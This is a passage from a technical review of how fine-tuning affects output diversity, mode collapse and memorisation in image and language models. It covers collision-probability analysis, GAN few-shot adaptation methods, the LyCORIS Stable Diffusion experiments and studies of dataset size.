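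In the ten-style example, the dataset contains no examples of nine of the styles. The geometric mixture therefore gives the trained style a probability of 1 for every finite λ, and the pull towards the base model has no effect. This is almost entirely due to those styles being completely absent. With 91 photographs of the main style and one of each of the other nine, the main style's probability at λ = 1 is 0.505 under the plain mixture and 0.515 under the geometric one.

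Using reverse KL to fit a dataset with gaps removes the unseen styles. A reverse penalty towards the base model does not remove them by itself. If the data term remains ordinary cross-entropy and only the penalty is reversed, as λKL(q‖p₀), the unseen styles survive, and at λ = 1 the trained style has a probability of about 0.48.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different optimum, proportional to p₀(y) · exp(reward(y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that this optimum can still concentrate on one kind of output. When β is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability, and equally rewarded outputs keep any imbalance in probability they had under the base model.

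### Variance, bias and alignment

These formulas describe exact optima. A real model fits a random sample imperfectly, and a different sample or random seed would produce a different model. Skobelev and colleagues studied how this affects diversity on average.

Take one fixed prompt, or in a language model one fixed context for the next token. Let p be the target distribution and q the fitted one, which varies from run to run. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

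E[C(q)] = Σ (E[q(a)])² + Σ Var(q(a))

Write the average model as E[q] = p + b, where b is the bias. Expanding the square gives the expected collision gap:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = Σ Var(q(a)) + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a)b(a)

The variance and the squared bias cannot be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call the alignment, can have either sign.

Variance alone can cause a complete collapse. Suppose the workshop makes two styles equally often, and each run trains on one photograph and reproduces only that photograph's style. Half the runs produce a model that draws only the first style, and the other half produce one that draws only the second. The average of these models matches the target exactly, so b = 0, but each model has a collision probability of 1, compared with the target's 0.5. Each style's probability has a variance of 0.25 across runs,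 and the two variances add up to 0.5, which is the whole gap. Pooling the outputs of many such models would restore the variety, but someone who trains a single adapter has only that adapter's outputs.

The sign of the alignment depends on which outcomes the average model gives too much probability and which it gives too little. Suppose there is no variation between runs, and 70% of the workshop's chairs are in one style and 10% in each of three others, so C(p) = 0.52.

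| Average model | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each style | 0.27 | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| 0.90 for the common style, 0.033 for each other | 0.05 | +0.24 | +0.29 |

The even model has moved probability from the common style to the rare ones and is over-dispersed, while the other model has moved probability towards the already common style and is collapsed. If the target is uniform over all possible outputs, the alignment is zero, because no output is more common than another.

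Before fine-tuning, the alignment equals 2(Σ p(a)p₀(a) − C(p)). It is positive when a draw from the base model matches a draw from the target more often than two draws from the target match each other. An image model asked for a chair in a style it has barely seen would normally start with negative alignment, because its outputs are too scattered to match the target often. A chat model that always gives the most popular survey answer would start with positive alignment. The decomposition therefore predicts no general direction for a small fine-tuning run.

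### A limit on the gap

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap cannot be large if the model is close to the target:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats the collision probability as the average similarity, scored from 0 to 1, between two independent outputs. Replacing pairs from p with pairs from q changes this average by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two pair distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the pair distributions. That divergence is twice the one between p and q, so the collision probability changes by at most the square root of the KL divergence between p and q. The argument holds for exact matches and for any other similarity score between 0 and 1, regardless of how the model was trained.

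A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the gap between the model's collision probability and the workshop's to 0.1. If the workshop makes four styles equally often, its collision probability is 0.25, so the model's must lie between 0.15 and 0.35. The effective number of styles is the reciprocal, between 2.9 and 6.7, which is a fairly loose guarantee for a model already close to the target.

The bound is uninformative once KL reaches 1, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Long outputs easily reach that point because KL adds up over tokens. At an average divergence of 0.002 per token, 500 tokens are enough. The bound is also weak when exact matches are rare. If the target has 1,000 equally likely outputs, its collision probability is 0.001, and a permitted gap of 0.1 would allow the model to repeat itself about a hundred times as often as the target does. For exact matches,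 Skobelev and colleagues give a sharper bound based on the squared differences between the probabilities. It held in all 150,000 contexts they tested in a synthetic language, where the error had a median of 14% of the bound and a maximum of 98%.

The KL in the bound runs from the target distribution to the model, so a low training loss does not guarantee that it is small. A model that has memorised 30 photographs has a very low training loss, but its KL from the target is very large because it assigns almost no probability to the workshop's other chairs. Loss on held-out examples is a better guide, but it equals the KL plus the target's entropy, which is unknown for real text or images.

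### The test on synthetic languages

Skobelev and colleagues needed many independent runs and a target with exactly known probabilities to measure each term of the decomposition. They built two artificial languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16. They trained 10,000 small transformers per language, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. Every run had its own data, initial weights and order of examples.

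One setting used a language with 1,024 tokens and models with about 6 million parameters that started from random weights. The models' initial outputs were far too varied, with R at about 0.24. The alignment was negative at every sample size, from 32,000 to a million sequences. At the smallest sizes, it outweighed the variance and squared bias, so the models were over-dispersed. Over most of the range, the variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment, so the models were collapsed.

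The other setting was closer to fine-tuning. The language had 50,000 tokens. The models had about 28 million parameters and first went through a short pre-training that concentrated their output on 32 common tokens. R started at about 5.2 and was still about 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500 sequences. By then the alignment had turned negative, and the variance term (3.9) was larger than the whole excess (3.5). The alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences and never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

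When the starting model had collapsed, most of the excess repetition at small sample sizes came, unexpectedly, from differences between runs, each of which had concentrated on something different. In both settings, larger samples moved diversity towards the target's level.

The two settings differ in language, model size and training as well as starting point, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting point. Neither language was narrow. In the first, the median context had the equivalent of 177 equally likely next tokens. The test is good evidence that limited data can push diversity in either direction, but it does not measure how a homogeneous dataset affects diversity.

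### Matching a narrow source and collapsing below it

As the fit improves, the model's diversity must approach that of the distribution the examples came from. If that distribution is uniform, the output therefore stays uniform. The survey and code experiments by Skobelev and colleagues show diversity moving toward that of the source with real data.

If the furniture maker takes 3,000 more photographs from the same spot beside the same window, they may include the rocking chair that was missing from the first 30, and the model can then learn to draw it. But the new photographs will all have the same angle as the old ones. The model's single angle therefore matches the source perfectly (R = 1), and more photographs from that spot will not change this.

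Comparing a model's outputs with held-out photographs from the same source can show whether uniform outputs reflect a narrow source or are less varied than the source. If the outputs are more repetitive than the photographs, the model has collapsed, and more examples or a better fit should help. If they are equally repetitive, the source is limiting variety, and only a different source or an influence from outside the dataset will increase it.

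Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied language models trained on answers written by two related teacher models. They explain the loss of variety as the expected result of maximum likelihood training, since the teachers' answers occupied a small region of the possible outputs and the trained model reproduced it. They recommend drawing examples from several models with different training.

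If λ is fixed, the pull towards the base model does not fade as data accumulates. At λ = 1, a model trained on a million photographs of one style would still put 45% of its chairs in the other nine styles. For the model to approach the target, λ has to shrink as the dataset grows. This happens automatically if the developer mixes in a fixed number of base-model samples, but not if they mix in a fixed share.

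### What the theory leaves out

Results on optima and bounds reveal little about how a model changes during training, although most fine-tuning runs stop before reaching an optimum. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on small photographs and found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, whether they measured it against training images or held-out ones. They had expected it to fall steadily until memorisation began. In the middle phase, the outputs were far from the target even though the training loss was already low. They have no explanation for the effect and did not see it in similar experiments on another image collection. They argue that researchers largely understand why diffusion models avoid copying, but not what the models learn before copying begins.

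The ten-style example also treats styles as separate, with probabilities that can change freely, whereas a network draws different styles using shared weights. Training on an oak dining chair changes weights that also help to draw oak stools, and the formulas give no way to calculate how much this affects the stools.

The largest gap in the theory is prompts unlike the training data. Every result above compares distributions for the same prompt. If no fine-tuning example resembles "a steel office desk" and the loss contains no base-model samples for it, every possible answer to that prompt has the same loss. Whether the desk will have oak legs then depends on how the network generalises, which the theory does not predict.

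In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer evidence of the effect on unrelated prompts. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned language models, including some trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their internal activations over the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference while the model answered ordinary requests, the answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about baking methods.

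Minder and colleagues amplified the difference, so their experiment does not show how often such content would appear in normal use. But the difference does affect the models' behaviour, since removing it made them worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The researchers suspect that the models overfit to something all the fine-tuning examples share. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned its intended task less well.

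## Experiments on image models as training proceeds

To see how a model changes during fine-tuning, researchers save copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals and score the images each one generates. The most detailed of these experiments date from before 2025 and used GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022), which are now outdated. Experiments on newer models mostly produced similar findings about training length, but measured diversity less thoroughly.

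### GANs adapted to ten images

In the GAN experiments, researchers usually started with a StyleGAN2 trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and fine-tuned it on ten pictures of another kind, such as sketches or caricatures. Giving the generator the same random numbers before and after fine-tuning shows how each face has changed.

According to Ojha and colleagues, plain fine-tuning works well with more than 1,000 images but fails with ten. The discriminator can memorise ten images, which forces the generator to reproduce them. Two faces that looked different in the base model may then become the same caricature.

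Their method, cross-domain correspondence, adds a loss that preserves how similar the base model's images are to one another. For a batch of random inputs, let sim(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the generator's internal activations for inputs i and j. For each i, the method converts these similarities into probabilities:

P_i(j) = exp(sim(i, j)) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(i, k))

The added loss is KL(P_i of the fine-tuned model ‖ P_i of the base model), summed over inputs and over layers of the generator.

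Suppose one face has a similarity of 0.9 to a second face and 0.5 to a third, which gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If fine-tuning turns all three into the same caricature, both similarities become 1, both probabilities become 0.50, and the loss is about 0.02. The loss is small even for a complete collapse, which is probably why Ojha and colleagues had to multiply it by 1,000 to 10,000. It also depends only on the differences between similarities, so the images can become somewhat more alike without any penalty. For example, if the similarities rise from 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.6, the loss stays at zero.

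The method also makes the discriminator less strict. The usual whole-image discriminator evaluates only images generated from inputs near ten fixed points. A patch discriminator evaluates small patches of all other images, so these need the right texture but not the layout of a training picture. Without the similarity loss, the caricatures had nearly the same head shape and hair. When the whole-image discriminator evaluated every image, the same blue hat kept appearing. With only the patch discriminator, the faces were more varied but distorted.

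Ojha and colleagues compared diversity using intra-cluster LPIPS, which is zero for exact copies of the training images:

| Method | Caricatures | Modigliani portraits | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Augmenting the ten images (ADA) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Training only scale and shift parameters (BSA) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Freezing part of the discriminator (FreezeD) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
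| Remapping the random inputs (MineGAN) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Penalising changes to important weights (EWC) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Cross-domain correspondence | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The scores have standard deviations of up to 0.07 across clusters, so small differences between them mean little. Training very few parameters did not preserve diversity by itself, since BSA scored no higher than plain fine-tuning. Part of the augmentation method's high score on caricatures may come from errors, because distortions such as 90° rotations leaked into the generated pictures.

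For sketches, the outputs of cross-domain correspondence were also closer to the full collection than those of plain fine-tuning, with an FID of 45.7 compared with 53.4 (lower is closer). EWC's outputs were slightly more varied than those of plain fine-tuning but further from the distribution of real sketches, with an FID of 71.3.

### Similar quality, different rates of loss

Zhao and colleagues tracked specialisation and diversity separately over 3,000 training steps. They adapted the face model to ten sketches, ten images of babies and ten images of people in sunglasses. At intervals they generated 1,000 images from the same random inputs, then measured specialisation with a classifier for the target domain and diversity with intra-cluster LPIPS.

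All the methods ended with similar classifier scores. Those that protected diversity most strongly took longer to reach them, most noticeably for babies, because the added loss competes with the GAN loss. Diversity fell under every existing method, but at very different rates. Plain fine-tuning lost diversity almost immediately and was copying the training images early in the run.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the better methods still have diversity left when quality stops improving. Their method, dual contrastive learning, rewards similar internal features in the base and fine-tuned models for the same random input, and pushes generated images away from the ten training images. On portraits by Otto Dix, it reached an intra-cluster LPIPS of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for cross-domain correspondence and 0.51 for plain fine-tuning.

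The classifier measures only whether an image looks like it belongs to the target domain, so a generator that copied ten sketches would also score well. "Similar quality" therefore means that the methods became about equally specialised, not that their images were equally good. The conclusion also assumes that the base model's diversity is worth keeping, which is reasonable for sketches of faces because they vary in much the same ways as photographs of faces.

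### Distant domains

The base model's structure may hinder adaptation when the target does not share it. *AdAM* (Zhao, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adapting the face model to ten images each of cats, dogs and wild animals. These targets are much further from the original faces than the usual ones. The FID between the face photographs and the target collection was 108 for people in sunglasses but 227 for cats. The table gives the FID of the generated images against each full target collection.

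| Method | Babies | Cats | Dogs | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 104.8 | 64.7 | 151.5 | 81.3 |
| EWC | 87.4 | 74.6 | 158.8 | 92.8 |
| Cross-domain correspondence | 74.4 | 176.2 | 171.0 | 135.1 |
| Dual contrastive learning | 52.6 | 156.8 | 171.4 | 115.9 |
| AdAM | 48.8 | 58.1 | 100.9 | 36.9 |

The methods that improved the images of babies made those of cats and dogs worse, adding caps, human hairstyles and glasses from the face model. On cats, EWC produced more varied images than plain fine-tuning (intra-cluster LPIPS of 0.587 compared with 0.490) but had a worse FID, so the extra variety presumably did not match that of real cats. Plain fine-tuning also failed, because it collapsed onto the ten training pictures.

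AdAM uses both the new images and the pre-trained model to determine what to preserve. A trial run of 500 steps estimates which of the network's filters matter for the new domain. The main run then limits how much those filters can change and trains the rest freely.

Sushko, Wang and Gall (2023), in *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation*, tried even less similar pairs, including faces to anime, churches to shells and horses to Pokémon. Their method preserves how the images change when the random input changes slightly, rather than what they look like or how far apart they are. If a small change makes a church larger or moves it to the left, the same change should do something similar to a shell. The loss compares the gradients of the two generators' internal features with respect to the input.

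When a model pre-trained on churches was fine-tuned on shells, this method reached a diversity score of 0.53 and an FID of 140.5. AdAM scored 0.28 and 152.4, and plain fine-tuning scored 0.22 and 205.3. Using the smoothness loss with the ordinary StyleGAN2 discriminator gave a higher diversity score of 0.62, but the images were poor, with an FID of 252.8.

These results complicate the objection to preserving source structure. Cross-domain correspondence beat plain fine-tuning on both scores for all three of these distant pairs, although it had done worse on every animal in the AdAM tests. The two studies used different targets and FID procedures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The images still support the objection, because cross-domain correspondence kept variety by drawing shells in the shape of churches.

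Sushko and colleagues also plotted FID and diversity during the horse-to-Pokémon runs. Plain fine-tuning, FreezeD and AdAM lost diversity very quickly. Cross-domain correspondence lost it more slowly, but its FID soon stopped improving. Only the smoothness method kept diversity high while FID continued to fall, which shows that a model can learn from ten images without a steep loss of diversity.

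### The LyCORIS study

Yeh and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, presented at ICLR in 2024. The experiment is named after LyCORIS, their library of fine-tuning methods. The 1,706 training images consisted of 776 pictures in seven styles, 571 of anime characters, 276 of film characters, 53 of stuffed toys and 30 of scenes. Each model learned all of these at once, with an invented word for each concept.

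The study compared native fine-tuning, which changes the chosen layers' weights directly, with LoRA, LoHa and LoKr, which train small adapters. LoHa multiplies two low-rank updates element by element, and LoKr builds its update from a Kronecker product, which makes a large matrix out of scaled copies of a smaller one. Both can produce updates of higher rank than LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

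Yeh and colleagues chose default settings for each method and varied one or two at a time, which gave 26 configurations. They trained each with three random seeds and saved checkpoints after 10, 30 and 50 epochs, for a total of 234 checkpoints. They then generated 14,900 images from each checkpoint, about 3.5 million in all.

To balance the concepts, the researchers repeated images from the smaller classes within each epoch, so an epoch was not a single pass through the dataset. The sculpture class had only four pictures, each repeated 50 times per epoch. The model had therefore trained on each of them 500 times by epoch 10 and 2,500 times by epoch 50, compared with 10 and 50 times for each of the 200 pictures in the largest style class.

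The researchers used four types of prompt. For the furniture maker's model, they would look like this:

- a training caption, such as "velmo chair, workshop, window, light from the left"
- the concept name alone, "velmo chair"
- new content, such as "a velmo chair on a beach"
- a new style, such as "a velmo chair in the style of watercolor painting"

They measured fidelity to the training images, agreement with the prompt, diversity among images from a single prompt (using the Vendi score) and how well the model preserved the base model's style. They ranked all the checkpoints on each measure and rescaled the ranks from 0 to 1. They left out prompts that mention no trained concept, so the scores do not measure whether trained concepts leak into unrelated images.

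### Training length, learning rate and capacity

Training for more epochs generally raised fidelity but lowered diversity, agreement with the prompt and preservation of the base model's style. A higher learning rate had much the same effect. However, training longer cannot make up for too low a rate. After 50 epochs of native fine-tuning at a rate of 10⁻⁶, the model had barely learned one of the scenes, a castle, and its image quality had already suffered.

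Increasing an adapter's capacity also had roughly the same effect as training for longer, provided that α grew in proportion to the rank r. With α fixed at 1, the effect could reverse, because the larger adapter learned more slowly. The default LoRA had rank 8 and α = 4, giving a scale factor α/r of 1/2, while a LoRA with rank 32 and α = 1 has a factor of 1/32, which is 16 times smaller. Yeh and colleagues proved that, for LoRA trained with Adam, reducing the factor this much is equivalent to dividing both the learning rate and the adapter's initial values by √16 = 4.

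In the castle pictures, larger adapters were also more prone to mode collapse. For the film character Bodhi Rook, models trained at lower learning rates produced visibly more varied pictures when the prompt was only his name. The more strongly fitted models tended to show him in clothes from the training set even when the prompt asked for a chef's outfit, but they could still change his pose and background.

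Average similarity is biased towards uniform outputs, which explains some of the apparent trade-off between fidelity and diversity. When Yeh and colleagues used squared centroid distance instead, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

### Methods and trained layers

Yeh and colleagues summarised the methods in a tentative ranking, in which 5 is best:

| Method | Fidelity | Agreement with prompt | Diversity |
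|---|---|---|---|
| Native, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| LoKr | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Native, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The order for diversity is exactly the reverse of the order for fidelity. Native fine-tuning is at both ends of each order, depending only on the learning rate. This suggests that many of the differences between methods come from how strongly each had fitted the data, and that a user could get much of the same effect by changing the settings of a single method. The pictures are consistent with this. A LoRA with more capacity fitted the castle more closely than a LoKr with less, although LoKr fitted it more closely at the default settings.

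The order is different for agreement with the prompt. Native fine-tuning at the higher rate had the best fidelity and still followed prompts better than LoRA or LoKr, so the choice of method can matter in addition to how strongly the model fits the data. Yeh and colleagues also warn that individual concepts often don't follow the ranking.

Restricting training to the attention layers substantially reduced fidelity but improved the other scores. Abukuma, an anime character with a complicated uniform, is an example of the loss of fidelity. The LoRA and LoKr adapters learned her uniform reasonably well when they also trained the feedforward layers, but not when they trained attention alone. Adding the convolutional layers made little measurable difference.

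### Captions

Captions determine which parts of a picture the invented word represents. Yeh and colleagues compared three kinds of caption. Short captions named only the concept, as in "a photo of [V]". Full captions added every tag that an automatic tagger produced. Adjusted captions, which the main experiment used, left out tags for features that belong to the concept, such as a character's hair colour.

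Short captions generally raised fidelity but made the model worse at following prompts and at preserving the base model's style. Full captions did the opposite, because the model tied parts of the concept to the tags. For example, the tagger repeatedly applied the tag "Christmas tree" to the sculpture pictures, so the model associated the sculpture with those words, and the invented word produced the background without the sculpture.

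Short and full captions both gave higher diversity than the adjusted captions, but for undesirable reasons. With short captions, the model associated the concept word with extra elements from the training pictures. With full captions, the word covered only part of the concept, so the rest could vary. For the furniture maker, a short caption would be "velmo chair" and an adjusted one would be "velmo chair, beside a window, seen from the left". The adjusted caption has separate words for the window and the angle, so the model need not associate them with "velmo".

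### Exceptions to the pattern

For scenes and toys, further training eventually lowered fidelity as well as diversity. Almost all the checkpoints at 30 and 50 epochs were overtrained for these classes, which had 4 to 12 pictures each. At that point fidelity and diversity no longer trade off, and an earlier checkpoint is better on both.

A few models improved after appearing to overfit. A LoHa adapter with rank 16 and α = 8 barely responded to new prompts after 10 epochs but followed them much better after 50. The same happened with all three random seeds, so it was probably not due to chance. Yeh and colleagues call this "overfit-then-generalize" and compare it to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as training continues. They saw a milder version with anime characters. With more training, one character was more likely to ride a horse when the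 prompt asked for it. They suspect this is because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was poor at anime before fine-tuning.

These patterns also varied between concepts. LoRA preserved the base model's style best for scenes, while native fine-tuning did so for Bodhi Rook. Models with larger LoKr adapters generated stuffed toys in a wider range of styles, perhaps because they had learned those styles from other pictures in the dataset. Parts of the waterfall and sculpture pictures appeared in images of the castle, mostly in the more strongly fitted models. More LoRA or LoHa capacity could worsen results on new prompts for the painter Félix Vallotton, whose training pictures all showed one type of object, but it helped with some other styles.

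### Newer experiments

*Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a case much like the furniture maker's problem. It fine-tuned a model on pictures of one desk, using LoRA at ranks 1 and 64, and compared samples as training went on. At both ranks, the model drew the desk more accurately, but the scenes around it became simpler and less varied.

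Capacity had the opposite effect to that in the LyCORIS study. The rank-1 adapter drew the desk accurately after 700 steps, compared with 1,800 for rank 64, but its scenes were less diverse, and it eventually reproduced training pictures whatever the prompt. The scale factor may be responsible here too, because α/r was 64 times larger at rank 1 if both adapters used the same α. However, the comparison involved only one desk, and the results were judged by eye.

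*Prompt to Polyp* (2025) fine-tuned Kandinsky 2.2 and FLUX, a newer transformer-based model, on medical images at ranks from 4 to 256, and found negligible differences in FID between ranks. FID varied considerably between random seeds, though less for FLUX, and ranks around 64 were slightly more stable. Since FID combines specialisation and diversity, a small change in one could have offset a change in the other.

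In *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025), every version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MRI scans produced images that were structurally more alike than the base model's. At 10,000 steps, a lower learning rate gave better results. Some of the drop in diversity was necessary, because the base model's images were far from real scans, and real brain scans resemble one another much more than those images did.

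Training fewer layers also helped in a newer experiment, this time without reducing specialisation. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) used LoRA to improve the written words in generated images. Training all the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, led to collapse even with 200,000 images. Training only the layers that control written words kept precision and recall roughly stable, and produced more legible text with 20,000 images than training all the cross-attention layers did with 200,000. Writing may be unusually easy to locate in a network, though, and the anime uniform in the LyCORIS study required training more layers.

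*T-LoRA* shows samples from models trained on a single image, at ranks 4, 16 and 64, in which ordinary LoRA often began to overfit before it had learned the subject. At 200 steps, one picture of a cat included a flower from the training image although the cat itself was still wrong. Stopping early would not have solved this, because the subject was learned after the incidental details. The paper's modified method took slightly longer to learn the subject but copied less of the position and background.

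*APT* treats this kind of overfitting as a shift in the model's noise predictions away from those of the base model. It monitors an indicator of overfitting during training and uses it to adjust data augmentation and the weighting of the loss. This avoids having to choose one stopping point in advance for every subject.

For FLUX, too little training can be as much of a problem as too much. Xiong and Yuan (2026), in *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching*, fine-tuned it on six datasets of 100 to several hundred images, and fine-tuned a model based on Stable Diffusion XL on three of them. With standard fine-tuning, the outputs often still looked like the base model's and lacked the features of the new domain. More aggressive settings tended to go too far and cause forgetting. Their method trains on whole images together with crops of parts and details. On FLUX, it raised the average similarity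 to the training images from 0.686 to 0.701, and agreement with prompts from 0.248 to 0.253. Both people and a language model ranked it above standard fine-tuning with 1.5 times as much training.

These two similarity scores rose together, which suggests that specialisation need not reduce prompt control. Neither score measures how much the images differ from one another, so diversity may still have fallen. The evidence that longer training narrows outputs is therefore weaker for FLUX than for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measures diversity in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but after training with rewards. Reward training has a different optimum from imitation of a narrow dataset, so a loss of diversity there may have a different cause.

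### What these designs can show about cause

When two runs share the same base model, data and seeds and differ only in learning rate, the learning rate causes any consistent difference between them. The LyCORIS study supports causal conclusions of this kind for learning rate, trained layers and capacity, at least for its dataset. The study used only three seeds, but results from hundreds of checkpoints broadly agree.

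Changing one setting at a time reveals little about combinations of settings. More capacity narrowed the outputs only while the scale factor stayed the same, and the effect reversed at α = 1. The desk experiment may be another such case. Anyone making a causal claim about rank has to state what happened to α and the learning rate.

Rank scores also don't show the size of an effect. A checkpoint with a diversity score of 0.8 did better than about 80% of the others, but the difference in Vendi score could be large or tiny. A reader can't work out from the ranks whether ten more epochs would reduce the effective number of chair types by two or by half of one.

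Comparing methods after a fixed number of steps can make slower training look like a better trade-off. Suppose the furniture maker trains two adapters for 1,000 steps, and the second gives more varied chairs but a weaker likeness. If the first had the same variety and likeness at step 600, the second is only slower. A fairer test matches checkpoints on one score and compares them on the other. The 2022 GAN study came close to this when it compared diversity after quality had levelled off, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* compares rewards between checkpoints with about the same diversity.

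Another difficulty is that the LyCORIS study trained its models on the castle together with waterfalls, sculptures and anime characters. The other pictures may have limited some overfitting but also caused some leakage. A model trained on the castle alone might start to produce less varied images sooner.

The GAN studies could hold back hundreds or thousands of pictures and check whether the outputs matched the target. The LyCORIS diversity scores only compare fine-tuned checkpoints with one another. They show that the generated castle pictures became more alike with longer training, but not how varied they should have been, because there were only five photographs of the castle and none were held back.

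## Experiments on the size and variety of the dataset

Larger sets of photographs are usually more varied, so comparing a small dataset with a large one doesn't separate the effects of size and variety. Training length also complicates the comparison. A model trained on a small dataset sees each image more often if the number of steps is fixed, and gets fewer updates if the number of passes is fixed. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that earlier studies of dataset size trained for more passes on the smaller sets, and so confused the effect of size with the effect of extra passes.

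### When copying begins

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on subsets of LAION-10k, a collection of about 10,000 captioned web images, varying only the size of the subset. Training on the largest subset, 8,192 images, ran for 262,144 steps with 16 images per step, or 512 passes through the subset. They held out another 1,024 images from training.

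During each run they computed the noise-prediction loss on both the training images and the held-out ones. Both losses fall while the model learns features that web images share. Once it starts to learn details of individual training images, only the training loss keeps falling, so the step at which the two curves separate marks the start of memorisation. The number of steps before this point grew in proportion to the number of training images, so doubling the images let a model train for about twice as long before it began to copy them.

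Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from around step 8,192, after 16 passes through the dataset. At that step, generated images were about as close to their nearest training image as real images in the collection were to their own nearest neighbours. By the last step this similarity had doubled, and some outputs were recognisable copies.

Early stopping therefore preserved novelty, but the experiment did not test whether it also preserved the base model's variety. The subsets were small but varied, and they resembled Stable Diffusion's pre-training data.

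The gap between the training and held-out losses can't be used to tell whether the model has learned a feature that all the photographs share. If the furniture maker holds out five of the 30 workshop photographs, those five also show the window, so learning to draw the window lowers both losses.

Favero and colleagues explain the proportional growth with a simplified model. Each of the P training images has a weight of 1/P in the loss. Learning to return one image depends mostly on noisy inputs close to it, so the signal for that image is P times weaker than for features common to all the images. In this model, memorisation takes at least on the order of P/σ^ν steps, where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the smoothness of the functions the model learns easily.

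A developer can use this relationship to plan a long run from short ones. In models trained from scratch, Favero and colleagues fitted the trend on sets of up to 2,048 images and predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%. Extrapolating down to 30 photographs is riskier. At one step per image, the ratio at the Stable Diffusion stopping point, training would stop at step 30, but the learning rate in that experiment warmed up until step 5,000.

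The method of fine-tuning also affects memorisation. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 to 2,000 pictures from Imagenette, a small collection of photographs in ten classes. Full fine-tuning led the model to memorise training images, even though it had been pre-trained on billions of others. LoRA was less prone to memorisation.

### Models trained from scratch

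Most of the evidence on dataset size comes from models without pre-training. Favero and colleagues trained models of about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 262,144 steps, about 1% of outputs were near-exact copies of training images with the largest set, compared with 100% with the smaller sets. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, around the onset of memorisation, when it produced no copies. Its FID then worsened as its outputs lost variety relative to the full collection.

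They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and gave both the same starting noise. Before the onset, the two models generated nearly identical faces. Afterwards, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set. The choice of examples therefore made little difference at first, which suggests that the variance between runs in the collision decomposition also depends on when training stops.

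In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) trained models on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images. They counted an output as an exact copy if its similarity to a training image passed a threshold set separately for each collection.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 56.6% | 47.9% | not tested |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 33.9% | 25.9% |
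| 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.46% | 6.1% |

Copying seems almost to vanish somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 images, but this depends on the threshold. With a looser threshold, which counts "potentially memorized" images, the CIFAR-10 rates were 79%, 76% and 53%. Shah and colleagues also changed the training method, using one fixed, noisy copy of each image for the high-noise part of training. With the same 1,000 faces, exact copies fell from 33.9% to 7.5%, and FID improved slightly.

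Marion and Wu also varied model size, training networks of 3 million to 201 million weights on CIFAR-10. Larger networks began to memorise sooner, but they came closer to the real images before that point. More data delayed memorisation, slowed it once it began, and improved the best result. A larger network is therefore not necessarily worse for a small dataset, but its training needs to stop earlier. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) similarly found that smaller networks needed less data than larger ones to stop copying.

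The two research groups disagree about whether the onset of memorisation depends on the number of training steps or the number of passes through the dataset. Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps before memorisation, so the number of passes stayed about the same. Favero and colleagues found, in networks with a single hidden layer, that the number of steps stayed the same whatever the batch size. A stopping point found with one batch size may therefore be wrong for another.

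Stopping training before the model memorises its data does not ensure that it has learned enough. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into one of m strings of lower-level symbols, over L levels. With v symbols per level, learning every rule takes about v·m^(L+1) examples, or 4,096 for v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced new, valid strings before it began to copy its training data, but a model trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying.

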